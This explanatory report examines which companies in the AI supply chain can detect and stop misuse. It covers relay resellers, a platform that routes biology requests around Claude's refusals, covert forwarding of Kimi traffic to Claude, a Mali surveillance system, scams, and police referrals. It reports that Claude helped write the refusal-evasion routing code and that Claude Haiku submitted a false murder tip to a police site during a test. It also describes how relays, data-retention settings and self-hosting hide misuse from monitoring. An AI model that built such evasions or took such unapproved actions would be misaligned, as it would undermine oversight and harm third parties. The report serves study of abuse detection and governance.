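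Other relays run on free credit. Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* says that Google offers AI start-ups up to $350,000 in credits and Anthropic up to $100,000, and that fraudsters register fake accounts in bulk to collect them. Okta, which sells login and identity software, also logged more than 105,000 attempts in one month to sign up for free trials at an AI video company, all from 251 internet addresses, an average of about 420 per address. That pattern is obvious during sign-up, but each account that gets through may look like an ordinary new customer.

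To a host, a relay can look like one very busy customer. In one of its biology cases, Anthropic found an account that served more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. One customer had Claude Opus 5 draft a complete grant application in about an hour, for research on orthopoxviruses, a group that includes the smallpox virus. Anthropic's classifiers did not block the work, partly because its stated aim was to weaken a virus.

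Anthropic could learn little about that customer from the account. Its age, email address and payment details were the reseller's, and its history combined the interests of a dozen people. A ban would stop the resale without revealing who wrote the grant application, and it would also cut off the other customers, some of whom may only have wanted help with programming.

Relays can also spread one customer's requests over many accounts. Fortune (2026) reports that one network described by Anthropic ran tens of thousands of accounts at once and divided requests among different API keys and cloud providers. Even a cloud company that examined its own customers perfectly would have seen only part of the network's traffic.

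The relay's operator may have the fullest record, since it has to return each answer to the customer who asked. But according to *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access*, some operators sell their request logs as training data for other models.

Customers may not get the model they pay for. The same article cites a test by the German research centre CISPA, in which a proxy service that claimed to offer Gemini 2.5 scored 37% on a set of medical questions, compared with 83.82% for Gemini through Google's API. Anthropic also found a group that sold cheap "Claude" access, sent the requests to a different model and stole its customers' login details. If one of those customers used the service for fraud, Anthropic would have no record of the conversation, even if the customer believed Claude had written the messages.

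Requests sent through a relay can still carry clues to who is behind them. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* reported that the company had used metadata, the technical details attached to requests, to trace accounts to specific researchers at the Chinese developer DeepSeek. They were collecting Claude's answers to train their own models, a practice known as distillation. Those researchers were behind the scheme, however, and a stranger who buys access from a reseller probably leaves fewer traces with the host, though the payment company may know the buyer's name.

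### The life-science platform

In May 2026, Anthropic's classifier blocked a grant application for work on a mosquito-borne virus. The application led investigators to a platform that was giving dozens of life-science researchers access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. Many were virologists, and they had links to both civilian and military institutions. The platform sent their requests through machines in the United States and used a service with zero data retention (ZDR), so the content wasn't available for later review.

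Anthropic says the blocked request would normally have gone through this platform. That suggests it arrived by another route, which may be why investigators had something to examine.

The platform's developer treated Claude's refusals as a problem for customers. Even before the investigation, the platform had a fallback that used a competitor's model for sensitive requests Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts it had linked to the platform, worked with partners to take down the relays, and told the other affected AI companies and government authorities. The operator regained access within days and within weeks was developing the platform through consumer subscriptions under new identities. Meanwhile, the researchers continued to reach Claude through companies with zero data retention (ZDR).

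The operator also extended the fallback to send biology requests to more permissive models, and a pre-release test failed if a request that Claude would normally reject reached Claude. Claude wrote much of the code for this because the operator presented the task as a way to reduce excessive refusals.

This change matters because a blocked request had started the investigation. If the platform sends such requests to another company from the start, Anthropic has no refusal to investigate. The other company receives the requests but doesn't know that Claude would have rejected them.

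Anthropic still saw some of the virus research. Claude helped edit the results, which described the changes to the virus as removing biological functions rather than adding them. An investigator who knew only about this later work might reasonably have thought it harmless.

The bans forced the operator to find new accounts, and Anthropic learned more about the platform by watching what happened next. But the bans did not end the researchers' access, so a count of banned accounts would have overstated the response's success.

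### Moonshot's customers

People who buy from a relay usually know they are trying to reach someone else's model, but customers of Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that develops the Kimi models, thought they were using Kimi. According to Anthropic, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 of their requests to Claude in ten days, most to Opus models, and showed them Claude's answers as if they came from Kimi.

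Moonshot used 5,380 fraudulent accounts, which averaged about 56 requests each, or fewer than six a day, an unremarkable amount for one person. If Moonshot assigned conversations to accounts at random, two conversations from the same customer would share an account only about once in 5,380 times. Checking accounts separately would then miss almost every pattern that developed across a customer's conversations. Anthropic says it tries to trace such accounts to the organisation behind them instead of banning them one by one.

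The relay sent customers' data to a company they had not chosen. An engineer building a system for a large Chinese state-owned company entered internal code and working login credentials from several companies. Another user, who Anthropic believes is probably affiliated with the Chinese military, uploaded surveillance data from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu and asked whether a particular person was behaving abnormally. Most of the accounts appeared to be in Singapore or Japan, so in these cases the text revealed more about the users than the account details did.

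Moonshot also saved at least some of the exchanges and used them for training. A customer who later asked Moonshot to delete a conversation might not have known that Anthropic had received it too. Anthropic would have had trouble finding the conversation by the customer's name, because the account was under someone else's name.

Anthropic says it doesn't know whether Moonshot told its customers about the forwarding. Anthropic competes with Moonshot, and outsiders cannot check the logs behind its accusation. 林 (2026), in *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑*, reports that Moonshot declined to comment to Bloomberg. Anthropic accuses DeepSeek of similarly forwarding requests from selected users, and DeepSeek had not answered a query that Bloomberg sent outside office hours.

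林 advises companies to ask an AI supplier who will process their requests, when it switches to another model, and where it keeps the data. These questions are sensible if the supplier is honest and its service is complicated, but a supplier that is hiding a relay can give false answers. The advice to remove working passwords from test material is safer because it does not depend on the supplier's honesty.

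### The Mali platform

With stolen keys and relays, a host still has a record, even if it points to the wrong person. The host's record stops altogether in the case of a surveillance platform in Mali.

Anthropic found that a single Claude subscriber, probably an independent consultant in Bamako, had used Claude to build a platform called Lakana 360 for Mali's state intelligence service. It covers roughly 25 million SIM cards on all three of the country's mobile networks. It collects call records, text messages and voice calls, flags people who use encryption, and can recognise a speaker who changes SIM cards. A language model writes an intelligence dossier on any phone number an officer enters. Malian law requires a court order before anyone discloses certain surveillance records, but the subscriber designed the platform to get around this.

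Claude did most of the engineering, so Anthropic had detailed evidence of what the platform was for. Anthropic banned the consultant's account, which ended Claude's part in the design work. But the finished platform runs on local machines with local models, so the ban did not shut it down.

Anthropic would see part of the work of building the platform but none of the individual dossiers. Hardly anyone else could fill that gap. The people under surveillance don't know which numbers officers have entered. The mobile networks probably have some record of the data they supply, but they operate under the same government that runs the platform.

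A ban during the design stage can still delay a project or leave it with faults that nobody can fix, but it has to come early. In a weapons case from Yemen, the developers had already built simulation software that worked offline, so they still had it after losing their Claude accounts.

### What remains visible with open weights

Anthropic does not name the local models in Lakana 360, but they were probably open-weight. The table lists records that other companies may still have of how people obtain and run such models. Most entries are inferences from what each company needs to know to provide its service.

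| Company | What it can record | What it usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Its own tests and any downloads from its own site | Who runs the copies, and for what |
| Model-sharing site | Who uploaded a model, its description and its downloads | What people do with it afterwards |
| Independent host | Accounts, prompts and outputs, if it keeps them | Anything a customer runs elsewhere |
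| Cloud company that rents out machines | The paying customer, computing load and network traffic | Prompts and outputs |

An independent host can see almost as much as a developer that serves its own model. Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, which came out of a 2024 workshop with the software-sharing site GitHub, points out that hosts of open models can monitor their use much as app builders can. An offender can avoid this monitoring by moving to a host that keeps no text or by running the model on a home computer.

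Partnership on AI suggests that model-sharing sites enforce rules against models tailored to make sexual images of people without their consent. The description and sample pictures of such a model may reveal its purpose before anyone uses it, but a general-purpose model's listing doesn't show that people will use it this way. Removing either kind of model does not delete the copies people have already downloaded.

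Cloud companies that rent out machines can see how hard the processors are working but normally can't see what the model is writing. A model that writes 10,000 phishing emails uses about as much computing as one that writes 10,000 product descriptions of the same length. Computing load is therefore almost useless for detecting fraud, although it can reveal that someone is using machines without permission.

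SiliconANGLE reports that Google observed suspected activity by UNC6508, an allegedly China-linked group, running open-weight models inside cloud systems it had broken into. This kept the group's prompts away from the monitoring on commercial APIs. *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks* (Ticong, 2026) reports that the group has targeted academic, medical and military research organisations in North America.

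The cloud company's record would name the breached organisation, just as a host's record names the owner of a stolen key. The organisation would, in effect, be hosting the model without knowing it. It could notice machines it never ordered or charges it didn't expect, and its security team might recover some prompts from the machines if the intruders had not deleted them. The model's developer would have no evidence to contribute.

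### The case for open weights

These gaps in observation are a drawback of open weights, which also have substantial benefits. Partnership on AI lists greater accountability, innovation and competition, and says that open models make important safety research possible. It also warns that when one company handles everything from the computing to the finished product, outsiders can see less and control becomes more centralised. Self-hosting also has a privacy benefit, since the arrangement that hides Mali's dossiers from Anthropic would let a hospital analyse patients' records without sending them to another company.

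The loss also depends on what a host could have observed. If the parcel fraudster had translated the courier's notice with a model running on a laptop, investigators would have lost little, since a host could not have recognised the fraud. The loss is much larger for Lakana 360, because a company hosting the model that writes the dossiers could have seen repeated requests about the private lives of people identified by phone number.

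Because of this difference, the average harmful request is a poor guide to how much evidence is lost to self-hosting. People whose requests would give them away have the strongest reason to run their own model, so self-hosting probably removes more of the revealing cases than of the ambiguous ones. But the consultant in Mali still used a hosted model for the engineering, perhaps because it was better at the work. As long as hosted models keep such an advantage, some offenders will leave a record while building a system, even if they leave none when using it.

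Restricting open weights now would not recover models people have already downloaded. For a new model, Partnership on AI suggests staged release, in which a developer widens access gradually. The developer could host the model on its own servers and check the records for misuse before deciding whether to publish the weights. Several months of hosted use would not reveal every later harm, but the developer would have some evidence from real users while it could still withdraw the model.

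## Choosing which layer should act

The last step of the procedure is to choose who should act, and the layer that observes a harm best is often a poor choice. In the parcel fraud, the courier noticed first but could only warn customers, while the bank, which could have held the payment, had no reason to do so. Even a layer that can observe and stop a harm may be the wrong one to act if its action would also stop many honest people or if the offender could switch to a substitute in five minutes.

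### Five questions about each layer

An investigator can compare the layers by asking the same questions about each, in this order.

1. Can it observe the harm? If not, it can act only on a warning from a layer that can.
2. Can it stop the event in time? Deleting a message after everyone has read it protects nobody.
3. What ordinary use would it also stop? The answer depends on the action as well as the signal, since an hour's delay costs an innocent customer much less than a ban.
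4. Does it bear the cost of failing? A company that loses nothing when it misses a fraud has little reason to pay people to look for one.
5. Will the harm move elsewhere? Blocking an offender helps only those victims whom the offender cannot reach by another route.

The table applies these questions to the parcel fraud.

| Layer | Observes the fraud? | Can stop it in time? | Ordinary use it would also stop | Who loses if it fails | Would the fraudster move? |
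|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host | No | Yes, by refusing the translation | Real couriers' notices | The victim | Yes, to any other translation tool |
| Translation app | Hardly, though it may know that the account is new | Yes, in the same way | New customers' notices | The victim | Yes, just as easily |
| Messaging service | Yes, from the pattern of sending | Yes, while the sending is under way | Messages from new businesses to many strangers | The victim | Yes, but with a new account each time |
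| Courier | Yes, from complaints | No, it can only warn people | None | The victim, and the courier's reputation | No, since nothing blocks him |
| Victim's bank | Not without a warning | Yes, by holding the payment | Small payments to other new payees | The victim or the bank, depending on the law | Partly, to other ways of paying |

The messaging service is the best choice here, and it could act without detecting anything. For example, it could limit new accounts to messaging 50 strangers an hour. The fraudster would then need 80 hours to reach 4,000 people, and the courier would hear from puzzled customers long before that. The limit would also slow down a new florist writing to a list of customers, but the service could lift it once the florist had proved its identity.

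The weak point in relying on the messaging service is that it does not lose the victims' money when it fails to stop a scam. Unless a law on scams makes it pay, it has to weigh a limit that annoys new customers against a loss that other people bear.

The host would be a poor choice even if it could recognise the fraud. If it refused 100 fraudsters and 95 of them used another translation tool, it would prevent only five frauds. Getting around a block is sometimes harder. The operator of the life-science platform regained access to Claude within days of Anthropic's bans, but had to build new identities to do it. The fraudster's next messaging account would also start under the same limit as the last one.

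### When a gatekeeper should be liable

If a company could stop a harm but has no reason to, a legislature can give it one by making it liable. Lawyers call such a company a gatekeeper. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should hold people liable for misconduct that they neither commit nor mainly profit from but might be able to prevent. The examples included accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud, and employers who hire illegal immigrants. Kraakman set four conditions:

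- The misconduct is serious, and practicable penalties for the wrongdoers do not deter it.
- Gatekeepers have too little private reason to prevent it.
- Gatekeepers can and will prevent it reliably, whatever the wrongdoers want and wherever else they could go.
- Legal rules can get gatekeepers to detect it at a reasonable cost.

Fraud from abroad usually meets the condition on penalties because the police seldom catch the people who commit it. Whether the other conditions are met depends on the kind of harm and on whether the layer is a host or an app builder.

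Hosts have some private reasons to prevent misuse, such as protecting their reputation and avoiding unpaid bills from stolen keys, but a fraudster's subscription is also revenue. Whether a host can reliably prevent a harm depends on how much the offender needs its model. Dozens of tools can translate a parcel notice, but far fewer can run most of a break-in, so a refusal to help with a break-in is harder to get around. That advantage is temporary, because open-weight models are only months behind. Break-ins may also be cheaper to detect, since an agent's tool calls against a stranger's server can give the host ample evidence, while no amount of spending would help it tell a fraudster's parcel notice from a courier's.

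App builders are usually worse gatekeepers, because there are thousands of them and an offender who is turned away can try the next one. An offender can also become an app builder, as the dating studio did, and liability for failing to stop a fraud adds little to the penalties for committing it. Honest app builders do have the advantage of knowing what their product is for. If someone asks the shop's parcel chatbot to build a fake login page, the shop can tell that something is wrong without a classifier. The shop also has its own reason to act, since the host may suspend the whole chatbot.

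Kraakman's conditions therefore support holding hosts liable only in a fairly narrow class of cases, where the harm is serious, appears in the host's records, and is hard to cause with a weaker model. A duty to keep logs and respond to warnings seems more reasonable for app builders than liability for every harm they miss.

Liability can also make a gatekeeper too careful. Suppose a host earns $20 a month from an account and would owe $1 million for a harm it failed to stop. It would save money by refusing any customer whose chance of causing that harm in a month was above one in 50,000. Nearly everyone it turned away would be innocent, and none could make the host pay for the mistake. A legislature can reduce this problem by making the host liable only if it skipped specified steps, such as reviewing flagged accounts within a set time.

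### The false police tip

Liability and good records won't stop a harm if nobody checks the records. In July 2026 a model's false murder tip went unnoticed for more than two months, although both ends of the chain had a record of it.

Anthropic was running an automated test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 made up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and then carried them out. One page was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect information about old killings. The Associated Press's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026) reports that on 18 July Claude filled in the site's form, indicating it might know something about one of the murders. The site marked the tip as spam and did not forward it to the police, who found it in the site's records only after Anthropic told them.

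The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, shut down the test, and told the police on 7 October. The police called the two-month delay "unacceptable".

Anthropic was the developer, host and app builder, so nobody else's contract or privacy rules kept it from seeing the evidence. But it took 72 days to find the tip and another nine to report it. A law requiring companies to report such incidents the day they discover them would have cut at most nine days from that delay, because the first 72 passed while Anthropic wasn't looking.

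The police site was better at controlling the harm than detecting it. It marked the false tip as spam, which kept it away from detectives, but nobody noticed that an AI model had written it, so the police had no reason to warn Anthropic. This protection takes little effort, but a filter that discards tips unread could also discard one from a real witness.

Stored records are hard to search thoroughly. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems during tests. The first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, relied on an AI agent and missed a set of transcripts from tests with internet access, including one break-in. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million it flagged. Anthropic found no other incidents as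 serious as the four already known. However, a search for break-ins may miss a false statement on a form that anyone is allowed to fill in.

Catching such an action before it happens would probably be easier than finding it afterwards among millions of transcripts. Anthropic added a validation step for future tests, according to the police. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists sensitive forms on real websites as one of four kinds of unintended action, and the company has switched off internet access in its internal tests until it is confident that its monitoring will catch such actions. This makes the tests less realistic but doesn't affect the public. A host that cut off its customers' agents in the same way would stop many of them from working, because submitting forms is their whole job.

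### Tumbler Ridge

OpenAI noticed a possible danger before the mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town in British Columbia, but was unable to stop it. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that OpenAI's misuse scans detected a local teenager's ChatGPT account in June 2025 and that the company banned it. In February 2026 the account's owner, by then 18, killed eight people and injured about 25.

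OpenAI had considered telling the police. Edelson, a law firm critical of the company, writes in the post *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* that about a dozen employees reviewed the activity and some wanted to contact Canadian police, but the company's leaders decided against it. The Republic, an Indiana newspaper, quotes OpenAI's threshold for a referral as "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". Cheng and Jones report for Reuters that OpenAI decided the activity fell short mainly because it could not identify credible or imminent planning. OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) after the shooting, which the force confirmed in *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026).

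A ban could stop the teenager from using that account but could not prevent a shooting that did not depend on ChatGPT. Only people nearby, such as the police or the family, could prevent such a shooting. OpenAI therefore had to decide how sure it needed to be before it alerted them.

One way to think about such a threshold is to compare the harm on each side. Let q be the probability that a user will attack someone, s the chance that a police visit would prevent the attack, L the harm of the attack, and C the harm that a visit does to an innocent user. A referral does more good than harm if qsL is greater than (1 − q)C, which means that

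q > C / (C + sL)

If an attack is 1,000 times as bad as a needless visit and a visit prevents half of attacks, the threshold is about 0.2%. A referral would then be worthwhile even if the police visited 499 innocent people for each attacker. If a needless visit is ten times as harmful as this assumes and a visit prevents only one attack in 20, the threshold rises to about 17%. Nobody knows the true values, and people may disagree about the threshold because they expect police visits to have different effects.

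#### The case for a high threshold

According to Edelson, part of OpenAI's argument to the *Globe and Mail* was that too many referrals could cause "distress" to a young person if officers turned up unannounced. Such a visit could also be dangerous for someone in a mental-health crisis.

Privacy is a further reason, which the formula leaves out because it counts only the people the police visit. Some people tell chatbots about violent thoughts they would never act on, and others use chatbots to write crime novels. If users learn that a conversation may go to the police, many will stop confiding, including some whom a sensible answer might have calmed. Because attackers are so rare among users, even an accurate classifier would mostly report innocent people to the police. A company with users worldwide also has to consider which police would receive its reports, because the same loose rule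 would pass private conversations to governments like Mali's.

These are good reasons to avoid automatic referrals, but they do not justify requiring signs of imminent planning. A person can plan an attack without typing the plan into a chatbot. The police may know things the host does not, such as earlier calls to the house or whether there are guns in it, but they cannot compare this information with the host's record while the host waits for that record to become conclusive.

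Roblox also had relevant information. The shooter had used Roblox Studio, a tool for making online games, to create a game about shooting people in a mall. Roblox told Reuters that the game had only seven visits and that it removed the account the day after the massacre. Shooting games are common, so the game would have been weak evidence by itself. It would have been stronger alongside the banned ChatGPT account, but neither company had a reason to ask the other.

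#### What changed afterwards

Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, reports that OpenAI gave no baseline for the number of referrals. Without earlier figures or data on outcomes, readers cannot tell whether the company now refers people more readily or whether the referrals helped. OpenAI is due to begin publishing safety reports in early 2027, which could answer both questions if they include this data.

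OpenAI is also making changes that don't involve the police. ChatGPT will withhold practical details about weapons from teenagers even when they show no sign of violent intent, and it can end conversations that are fixated on violence. These measures need much less certainty than a referral because a mistake would deny an innocent teenager an answer, while a mistaken referral could bring the police to their home. But like the ban, they can't control what the person does outside the conversation.

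The courts may settle part of the argument. In September, British Columbia and the local school board sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging that the company chose not to warn the police (Sharma, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). The claims rely on California law, and no court has yet applied a duty to warn to an AI company. The best-known Californian precedent is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), which held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect someone their patient seriously threatens. A host has only an account and some text, whereas the therapist in *Tarasoff* had met the patient, who had a particular victim in mind.

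Outsiders also lack the documents they would need to judge OpenAI's decision. British Columbia's privacy commissioner ordered the company to produce records related to the shooting, and OpenAI is contesting the order, according to *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order* (The Canadian Press, 2026).

### How laws divide the duties

Most AI laws assign duties by role and contain little about particular harms. The European Union's AI Act covers the whole chain. It classes any organisation that uses an AI system professionally as a deployer, which includes the online shop with the parcel chatbot. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, is narrower and puts its duties on developers of the most powerful models. The table compares both laws with the industry's position, which BSA's *Effective Accountability Along the AI Value Chain* sets out on behalf of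 business software companies.

| Scheme | Developer | App builder | Deployer |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Documents the model and informs app builders. For models with systemic risk, also assesses and reduces risks and reports serious incidents | For high-risk systems, manages risks and builds in automatic logs | For high-risk systems, supervises use, keeps logs for at least six months and stops using a system that poses a risk |
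| California's 2025 law | Publishes a safety framework and reports critical safety incidents | No duties | No duties |
| BSA's position | Answers for the model's design and training | Answers for its changes to the model | Oversees use, reviews outputs and takes complaints |

The EU's duties take effect in stages. Those for general-purpose models, such as the ones behind Claude and ChatGPT, have applied since 2 August 2025. Those for most high-risk systems were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit scoring. An investigator hoping to find six months of logs should check whether the delay covers the system.

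For fraud, the logs may not exist. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) gives medical diagnosis, credit scoring and the screening of job applicants as examples of where the Act's stricter duties for high-risk systems apply. General translation apps and dating apps are not normally high-risk systems. The Act was written mainly to address systems that go wrong when honest organisations use them, so the best records it produces will often cover events other than fraud.

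California's law has a different gap. A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but the deadline runs from when the developer discovers the incident. Neither the police tip nor the Tumbler Ridge account would have counted as a critical safety incident, because the definition covers events like the theft of a model's weights or the loss of control over a model, and only if someone is hurt.

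#### Industry and its critics

BSA argues that responsibilities should fit each company's role, because a company can only act on information it has. Developers "generally lack information about how other companies deploy their AI tools", while deployers know what the tools are for and receive the complaints. BSA points to privacy law, which already distinguishes companies that decide how to use personal data from those that process it for them.

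AWS's rules partly support this, since they keep developers from seeing customers' prompts. But those rules are a choice, and in June 2026 they were different for the newest Claude models. If a company's duties depended only on what it knew, it could reduce them by arranging to know less.

Reed and colleagues, whose research Microsoft helped to fund, start from much the same facts as BSA but treat missing information as a problem for regulators to fix rather than a reason to limit a company's duties. Because so much of the knowledge and control lies outside the business that uses the AI, they want regulators to oversee the rest of the supply chain too. That business would remain primarily responsible, but developers and intermediaries would also be responsible according to what they contributed to the risk, what they knew and what they could have prevented.

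Their approach has its own difficulty because someone has to work out each company's share after the event, from records that may be incomplete. BSA's division is easier to apply because a company can tell in advance what it has to do.

Teichmann derives the EU's division from four principles: control, foreseeability, capability and benefit (who profits). The Act relaxes some documentation duties for open-weight models because, according to Teichmann, a developer who has released the weights no longer controls how people use them. That is fair for what happens after release, but the developer chose to give up that control, so it should still have to answer for the decision to publish. The Act partly reflects this, since the exemption does not cover models with systemic risk.

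BSA's scheme has a bigger problem with misuse, because it relies most heavily on the deployer, and the deployer may be the offender. In the dating-app case, the studio that deployed the system was defrauding its users. It knew exactly what the system was for, controlled how it worked and heard every complaint, so by BSA's reasoning it was the company best placed to protect them. Duties on deployers work only if another layer has a duty to notice when the deployer is the offender. In this case, Anthropic and the app stores had some of the evidence, and the payment companies could have stopped the payments.

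## Fraud

Most scams follow a similar course, with or without AI. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), a report on operations the company had banned, divides it into three stages. The "ping" is the first contact, such as a text message or an advert that appeals to the target's interests. The "zing" stirs up a strong emotion, such as attraction or fear, to make the target easier to manipulate. In the "sting", the scammer takes the target's money. The zing can last weeks in a romance scam, while the parcel notice covers all three stages in a couple of lines.

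A different company usually handles each stage. An ad network or phone carrier delivers the ping, the zing often happens in private messages, and a bank makes the payment. An AI host may have text from all three if the scammers use its model throughout. But the stages describe only what happens to the victim. A table that uses them as rows should also include rows for the scammers' office work, which left the best evidence in the case below.

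### Operation "Date Bait"

"Date Bait" is OpenAI's name for a scam that targeted Indonesian men and very likely operated from Cambodia. The company banned a cluster of ChatGPT accounts and one API customer, and thought the scam was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month.

The ping was a set of paid social media adverts for "Klub Romantis", a supposed high-end dating and escort service. The scammers wrote the adverts with ChatGPT and aimed them at men with expensive tastes, using keywords such as "golf", "yachts" and "fine dining". The adverts linked to an AI chatbot that played a flirtatious receptionist. It asked each man to choose from a menu of women and relationships, then sent him to Telegram with a tracking link and a promo code.

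On Telegram, automated messages and human workers using ChatGPT continued flirting with the man and invited him to join a dating site called LoveCode or SexAction, where AI-generated announcements congratulated imaginary clients on their prizes. A "mentor" then pressed him to complete a series of increasingly expensive "tasks", such as buying a VIP card or putting down a hotel deposit. He paid by bank transfer or digital wallet.

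The scammers called the last and largest payment the "kill". In one letter, they told a victim to pay 20.5 million rupiah to correct an invented data error. OpenAI converts this to $12,000, but at early 2026 exchange rates it was about $1,200. Once a man had paid as much as he could, the scammers blocked him on Telegram and marked his case as closed.

### What OpenAI had

OpenAI could have learned little from the adverts, because a genuine dating service also needs advertising copy. The flirting was ambiguous too, as it was in the dating-app network that Anthropic found. But the Date Bait workers also used ChatGPT to run their business, having it translate between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking staff, analyse the accounts and write daily reports on the victims. One report showed each victim's identity and status, the staff assigned to him and his estimated "kill" value.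 A few users asked for tax advice and gave their occupation as "scammer".

These reports are a far better signal of fraud than the chats. A legitimate dating service has no reason to calculate every morning how much money it can extract from each customer before blocking him, so the false positive rate should be close to zero. The detection rate is harder to estimate, because other scam operations may produce the same reports in a spreadsheet or with a self-hosted model. OpenAI doesn't say what first drew its attention to the accounts.

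The reports also identified men who had not yet made the final payment. Banning the accounts stopped the scammers from using the model for translation and copywriting, but the workers could still message those men on Telegram. Only someone who contacted the victims or blocked their payments could protect them directly. OpenAI's account of the case does not mention any warning to the victims. A mistaken warning would do much less harm than a mistaken ban, so OpenAI would not need to be very sure before asking a bank or the police to pass one on.

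OpenAI could not verify how much harm the scam had done. Its main evidence was what the scammers typed, which suggested that they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and taking thousands of dollars a day. But workers may exaggerate to please a supervisor, and a man they listed as promising may have stopped replying. The banks' records could have shown how much money the scammers took.

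### What the other companies would have had

OpenAI does not name the social network or the banks, so an outsider has to infer what information they had. The social network would have had the advertiser's account and payment method, the keywords, the link and any complaints. It could also have followed the link and reached the receptionist. OpenAI thinks the targeted adverts were a key driver of engagement. That makes the social network a good place to stop the scam, because a man who never sees the advert is unlikely to reach the mentor.

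Telegram would have had the scammers' accounts and their contacts. It probably had the text as well, because its ordinary chats are not end-to-end encrypted. Many men arrived through the same kind of tracking link, talked to a receptionist and then a mentor, and were then blocked. It is unusual for a business to keep blocking its own customers, even though blocking is common on messaging services.

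The victim's bank would have seen a series of growing payments, perhaps to several new payees. The receiving bank may have seen a clearer pattern of many unrelated men paying into one account.

If the chatbot put the Telegram link in its replies, OpenAI could have given Telegram the link without disclosing any victim's messages. It could likewise have given a bank any account number that appeared in a request for payment.

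### Phishing emails and filters

A phishing email gives the receiving side much less information than a long romance scam does. *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025) tested how often such emails succeed. The researchers recruited 108 older volunteers through a seniors' community and a seniors' computer club in California, and told them only that the study was about emails. Each volunteer received one to three AI-written phishing emails. Each email had a unique link, so the researchers could tell who had clicked, and the link led to a page explaining the study.

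Twelve of the 108 volunteers (11%) clicked. With a sample this small, the true rate for similar people could be from about 6% to 18%. The researchers sent 268 emails, so about 4.5% got a click.

The researchers call these volunteers "compromised", but nobody lost money, and some might have stopped at a page that asked for their bank details. On the other hand, people who know they are in a study of emails may be more careful than usual. The trial also included no emails written by humans, so it shows that AI-written phishing can work on older people, but not that it works better than phishing written by humans.

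One of the volunteers who clicked, a retired physician aged 85, told the researchers that he had recently almost lost money to a real phishing scam, but his bank declined the transaction.

The trial did not measure how many phishing emails a filter would stop. Heiding and Lermen argue that filtering will be difficult, because a model can write a different email for every recipient and many filters look for known wording. They agree with Narayanan and Kapoor that a filter cannot identify a phishing email from its text alone. AI-based filters are also vulnerable because an attacker can hide instructions in the email. In a 2025 case they cite, hidden text triggered a false security warning in Gmail.

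This argument is convincing for filters that look only at the text. But an email provider also knows which server sent an email, how new the sender's domain is and how many strangers received something similar. At the trial's click rate, 1,000 delivered emails would get about 45 clicks, and a filter that stopped nine in ten emails would cut this to four or five. The fraudster could make up the difference by sending ten times as many emails, which would cost almost nothing to write, but the extra volume would make the pattern easier to notice.

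Heiding and Lermen prefer systems that let recipients verify who sent a message. These would help when a fraudster pretends to be a real bank. They would help less against one of the trial's emails, in which an invented organisation offered free coffee at a charity event, because the check would only confirm that the invented organisation had sent it. The researchers also suggest identity checks for people who buy domain names, which would make such senders easier to trace.

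### Meta's scam adverts

The social network in a case like Date Bait can observe the scam early and stop it, but it also earns money from the adverts. The best public evidence of how a company handles this conflict concerns Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. In November 2025, Reuters reporter Jeff Horwitz described some of Meta's internal documents in an article included in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*.

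In late 2024 Meta projected that about 10% of its revenue for the year, or $16 billion, would come from adverts for scams and banned goods. It estimated that its users saw 15 billion adverts a day that showed clear signs of fraud, and that these adverts earned it about $7 billion a year.

Meta's own warning systems had already flagged many of the advertisers involved. But Meta banned an advertiser only if those systems put the chance of fraud at 95% or higher. It let other likely scammers stay but charged them more to win ad auctions, a penalty it hoped would discourage them.

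The formula for police referrals also applies here. If a ban always works, a 95% threshold makes sense only if banning an honest advertiser does 19 times as much harm as leaving a scammer in place. If half of banned scammers return under new names, the ratio still has to be more than nine. A wrongful ban can ruin a small business, but it's hard to believe that the typical one does so much more harm than a scam campaign. Meta would have banned none of 1,000 advertisers that each had an 80% chance of being fraudulent, and so kept about 800 scammers.

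Meta also had measures that needed less certainty than a ban, such as checking an advertiser's identity before running the advert. The documents suggest cost was an obstacle. In early 2025, the team that vetted advertisers could not take action that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue, or about $135 million over six months. Meta estimated that the scam adverts with the highest legal risk brought in $3.5 billion over the same length of time. Even if the team made no mistakes, it could have removed only about 4% of that income.

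Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, told Reuters that the documents gave a selective and distorted view. He called the 10% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate adverts, but declined to give a new figure. He also said that the 0.15% was not a hard limit, that user reports of scam adverts had fallen by 58% in 18 months, and that Meta had removed more than 134 million scam adverts in 2025. The fall in reports is encouraging, though users may also stop reporting if nothing happens. According to a 2023 document, Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of valid reports about scammers messaging its users.

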